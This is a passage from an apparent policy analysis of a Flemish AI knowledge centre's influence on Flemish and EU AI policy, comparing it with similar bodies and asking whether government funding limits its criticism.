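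None of the six points is known to have become a rule. The OECD classifies the project as non-binding, and six weeks is very little time for an administration to adopt anything. For now the project is a clear case of access. A decision by the administration's steering body for information and ICT policy, or new guidance from the AI Expertise Centre, would count as uptake. Such guidance seems more likely than usual, because the unit that would write it also helped to write the vision. But the unit's involvement would also make the centre's contribution hard to isolate, since a new procedure could just as well have been UNESCO's idea or the unit's.

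### Where the administration's principles came from

The history of those principles is a good example of documented influence, though not by the centre. It begins with Audit Vlaanderen's *Thema-audit Artificiële intelligentie (AI)* (2023), which examined three Flemish agencies that had started early with AI. Flanders Investment & Trade, the export agency, used AI to suggest answers to its advisers. The agricultural institute ILVO had tried using it to detect weeds in aerial photographs. The employment service VDAB used 11 AI applications, some for job seekers and others for its own staff.

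The auditors found that the administration had no overall long-term vision for AI. The 2019 plan had mentioned an AI programme for the administration, but the responsible agency gave it little priority until 2022. The auditors recommended a common strategy that would set out basic principles and preconditions and give one organisation an overall mandate. The steering body agreed, and Digitaal Vlaanderen set up an AI Competence Center, apparently an earlier name for the AI Expertise Centre. In February 2024, eight months after the audit, Digitaal Vlaanderen set out the principles in its *Principedocument Vlaamse AI-strategie*. The auditors' advice was therefore taken up, and it also led to a new unit.

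Under six principles, AI in Flemish public bodies must be democratic, trustworthy, human-centred and sustainable, the bodies must use and manage data correctly, and their staff must be competent. Trustworthy AI must meet eight further conditions, including transparency, human oversight and privacy. Digitaal Vlaanderen also advises public bodies to consult the people an AI application affects.

That advice would fit the centre's specialism in participation, but there is no sign that it came from the centre. Digitaal Vlaanderen credits the principles to representatives of Flemish and local administrations and says the European Commission's ethics guidelines inspired the eight conditions, without crediting the centre for either.

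The auditors mention the centre once, as a body that advises policymakers on AI and data. They suggest that an organisation such as Digitaal Vlaanderen should act as the administration's knowledge centre for AI, follow European legislation and explain it to the agencies. The Knowledge Centre was already doing much the same for companies. The auditors may have wanted an organisation inside the administration that could also supply software and technical support, which the centre cannot do. A role that the centre might have claimed went to another organisation, and the centre now reaches the administration mainly as that organisation's partner.

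### Policy prototyping and the AI Act

At the European level, the centre has tried a more unusual method, policy prototyping, which tests a draft rule on the people who will have to follow it. For example, if a law requires instructions for the users of an AI system, participants write such instructions and others judge whether they are clear enough to use. Lawmakers can then discover that a term is vague, or that a duty takes far more work than they expected, while they can still change the text.

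The centre applied the method to two transparency duties in the draft AI Act. The first requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions, and the second requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI. The instructions matter to a company that buys software to rank job applicants, because its personnel manager can hardly oversee the ranking without knowing where the software tends to make mistakes.

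The centre published its findings in early 2024, which was late for changing the Act because EU negotiators had reached a political agreement in December 2023. Both duties are in the final Act, but they were already in the Commission's first proposal of 2021, so their inclusion doesn't show that lawmakers used the findings. The findings could still improve guidance, for example through a model set of instructions, but no official guidance is known to draw on them. It is also doubtful that the test shows the centre had access to lawmakers, because an organisation can run such a test without a lawmaker asking for it.

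Participants may have benefited directly, since a firm that has already drafted its instructions has a head start. How useful the findings are to everyone else depends on who took part. Organisations that volunteer for a test of AI law probably know more about it than the average small company, which may struggle with duties that the volunteers find manageable.

Most of the centre's known work on the AI Act begins once the text is final. For example, the timeline it published after the Digital Omnibus could well affect companies, but it does not influence the rules.

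### The concept paper in the Flemish Parliament

On 1 April 2026 five members of the Flemish Parliament submitted *Economische groei en een toekomstbestendige arbeidsmarkt met artificiële intelligentie* (De Roo, Van Rompuy and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper meant to open a political debate about new legislation. They argue that Flanders is unprepared for AI agents, systems that carry out series of tasks on their own. They mention the centre twice, once as a source of advice for companies and individuals, alongside the training offered by VDAB and the Flemish AI Academy.

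De Roo and colleagues also write that the centre's role "is being further anchored" so that it can give systematic advice on the ethical and social implications of AI. This would be a real change from advising on request. But they cite no decision, budget or date, and the effect would depend on the form the anchoring takes, since a place in a steering group is quite different from a legal right to be consulted.

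The paper has 87 footnotes but cites none of the centre's publications. For public opinion it uses imec's yearly digimeter survey, which found that 40 per cent of working and studying Flemish people worry that AI could take over tasks in their job. The centre's own survey of trust in AI would have been an obvious alternative. For AI in companies the paper relies on the AI barometer of the department WEWIS and the research centre ECOOM. The paper is therefore evidence that some politicians know the centre and want it to advise, and weak evidence that they don't use what it writes.

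A change in the parliament's focus may be part of the explanation. According to De Roo and colleagues, the parliament concentrated on ethics and law in 2022, moved to economic growth in 2024, and should now prepare for disruption of the labour market. They write that the principles in the Vlaams Parlement's *Resolutie over de kansen van artificiële intelligentie* (2022) have since become the guideline for the AI Expertise Centre. The officials who wrote the 2024 principles could therefore have used the resolution, the European guidelines or both. The Knowledge Centre may have advised the members who drafted the resolution, but there is no evidence that it did.

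In the concept paper, De Roo and colleagues also want Flanders to set up "regulatory sandboxes" for AI as soon as possible. In a sandbox, a company tests a new system under an authority's supervision. This is close to policy prototyping, but it mainly tests the product rather than the rule. Flemish law already allows zones with lighter rules, but none exists, and the use of experimental legislation is fragmented. The five members propose a central expertise centre for such experiments within VLAIO. They give the Knowledge Centre no role in it, although its experience with prototyping would be relevant.

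### The High AI Council and the education framework

In June 2026 the Flemish government presented a vision document on AI in education, business and government. One of its measures is a High AI Council. The council is to advise the government on AI in the public sector and its effects on the labour market, according to a report in the newspaper De Tijd, excerpted in Drimble's *Vlaanderen richt Hoge AI-raad op* (2026).

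Education minister Zuhal Demir has asked the five Flemish universities to develop a framework for the use of AI in education, according to Belga's *Flemish universities to develop AI framework for education*. The government is allocating EUR 10 million for this, about thirteen times the centre's yearly grant, but the article does not give the number of years. The universities will work with universities of applied sciences, research institutions and private partners. Schools will decide for themselves how to use AI, but Demir wants safety rules so that they don't have to assess "legal, technical and ethical risks individually".

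The centre specialises in assessing such risks, yet Belga does not mention it in its coverage of either measure. The new bodies may displace it. The centre's mandate includes advising on policy, but a minister with a question about AI in the public sector may now turn to the council, whose name alone suggests higher standing. On education, the government gave a large assignment directly to the universities. If this continues, the centre will keep its courses and tools for companies but lose much of its advisory role.

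They may instead draw on the centre. Members of an advisory council usually have other jobs and need someone to do the research and write the drafts. The centre has been collecting legal and ethical knowledge since 2019 and has just worked on the administration's own governance. Three of the five universities (VUB, KU Leuven and Ghent University) run the centre, so its staff could contribute to the education framework as university employees. The framework could also build on the Flemish government's earlier vision paper, which set out basic requirements and guidelines for responsible AI in schools.

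For education, the second reading seems more likely, though the credit and the money may go to the universities rather than the centre. For the council, it is too early to choose between the readings. The council's membership, the organisation that runs its secretariat and the centre's new covenant would largely settle the question. The promise to anchor the centre's role predates the vision document, and it is unclear whether the government still intends to keep that promise alongside a new council.

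### Four comparable bodies

Other public-interest bodies also study AI and society. They include FARI in Brussels and TRAIL (Trusted AI Labs), which brings together universities and research centres in French-speaking Belgium. The ELSA Labs are Dutch research partnerships, each focused on one field, such as defence, public safety or debt. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London researches how data and AI affect society and argues for policy changes.

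| Body | Main funding | Independence | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Centre | Flemish government, EUR 756,000 in 2025 | University staff, but one department pays | Governance vision with UNESCO, guides and courses |
| TRAIL | Walloon Region | Academic, within a regional AI programme | Shared research and tools for companies |
| FARI | Brussels-Capital Region and EU funds | Academic, but works with the region's own public services | Projects with public services, a guide with the Knowledge Centre |
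| ELSA Labs | Largely competitive research grants | Academic, with government and companies as partners | Research on AI in specific fields |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Nuffield Foundation, a charity | No dependence on government for its core funding | An impact assessment that the NHS in England agreed in 2022 to trial |

Like the centre, the other four have no enforcement powers, so all of them depend on persuasion.

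TRAIL is the least similar to the centre. It mainly develops AI methods and brings them to industry, so it more closely resembles the Flanders AI Research Programme. Wallonia has no obvious equivalent of the Knowledge Centre. FARI is much more similar to the centre and is also its partner. The two introduced ALLY, a guide that Maccarini describes on FARI's website as helping organisations that want to set up a governance strategy for trustworthy AI. FARI combines such advice with research and with projects for Brussels public services, so it can observe what happens when officials use a system, which the centre mostly has to learn from others.

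The ELSA Labs include civil society alongside researchers, government and companies, whereas the bodies that govern the Flemish plan do not. A lab that spends years on one problem, such as the use of AI in helping people with debts, can also learn more about it than a centre that has to answer questions from every sector. But when a lab's research grant ends, its staff may leave, and towns may have nobody to call with questions. The centre's recurrent funding is small but has kept it going for seven years.

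The Ada Lovelace Institute has the clearest example of uptake in this group. It designed a method for assessing the possible effects of an AI system on patients and others before researchers get access to medical images, and the health service agreed to try it. This would count as an effect only if the health service changed or refused a project because of the assessment. The comparison is a little unfair to the centre, because the institute was founded to influence policy, while the Flemish government created the centre largely to help companies use AI responsibly. If an employer rewrites a recruitment procedure after one of the centre's courses, that is an effect too, but such changes seldom leave a public record.

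### Does government money limit criticism?

There are good reasons to think that the centre's funding discourages it from criticising Flemish AI projects. The department that pays its basic grant and negotiates its covenant also runs the plan for spreading AI. Even without a threat from officials, staff can see that a harsh report on a Flemish AI project could make the next negotiation unpleasant. The centre is not known to have published such a report.

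The small size of the Flemish AI world adds to the problem. *AI in Vlaanderen*, an overview of the field by De Moor, De Vos and colleagues, discloses that all its authors are involved in the Flemish AI programme, including Rob Heyman, the centre's coordinator. Such people know the subject best, but they would find it awkward to conclude that the programme was a mistake.

The centre's staff do criticise public authorities, and they work at universities, which protect academic freedom. Their comments on the European Commission's White Paper, which AIhub published, were fairly easy to make because the Commission does not pay the centre's grant. But the vision of October 2026 concerns the Flemish administration itself, and there the centre insists that proclaiming principles is not enough. The centre made this mild criticism together with the unit responsible for those principles, which is perhaps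 why it has some chance of being heard.

The centre's mandate probably limits its criticism more than its funding does. Audit Vlaanderen is also funded with Flemish public money, yet in its 2023 audit it criticised the administration for having no long-term vision for AI. Auditors can do this because their task is to find faults and the administration has to respond. The centre has no such task, and nobody has to respond to it. The limit is likely to show in its choice of subjects. The centre has to produce guides, courses and tools, and it could be honest in all of them without ever examining whether a particular government system should exist.

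Private funding would still leave the centre under some constraints, because a foundation has its own priorities and can end a grant. The Ada Lovelace Institute is freer to criticise a government's AI policy, but it has to earn access to officials, which the centre gets partly because they already know and fund it. The Flemish government could give the centre more freedom at little cost, for instance by letting it choose some of its own investigations and committing to reply to them publicly.
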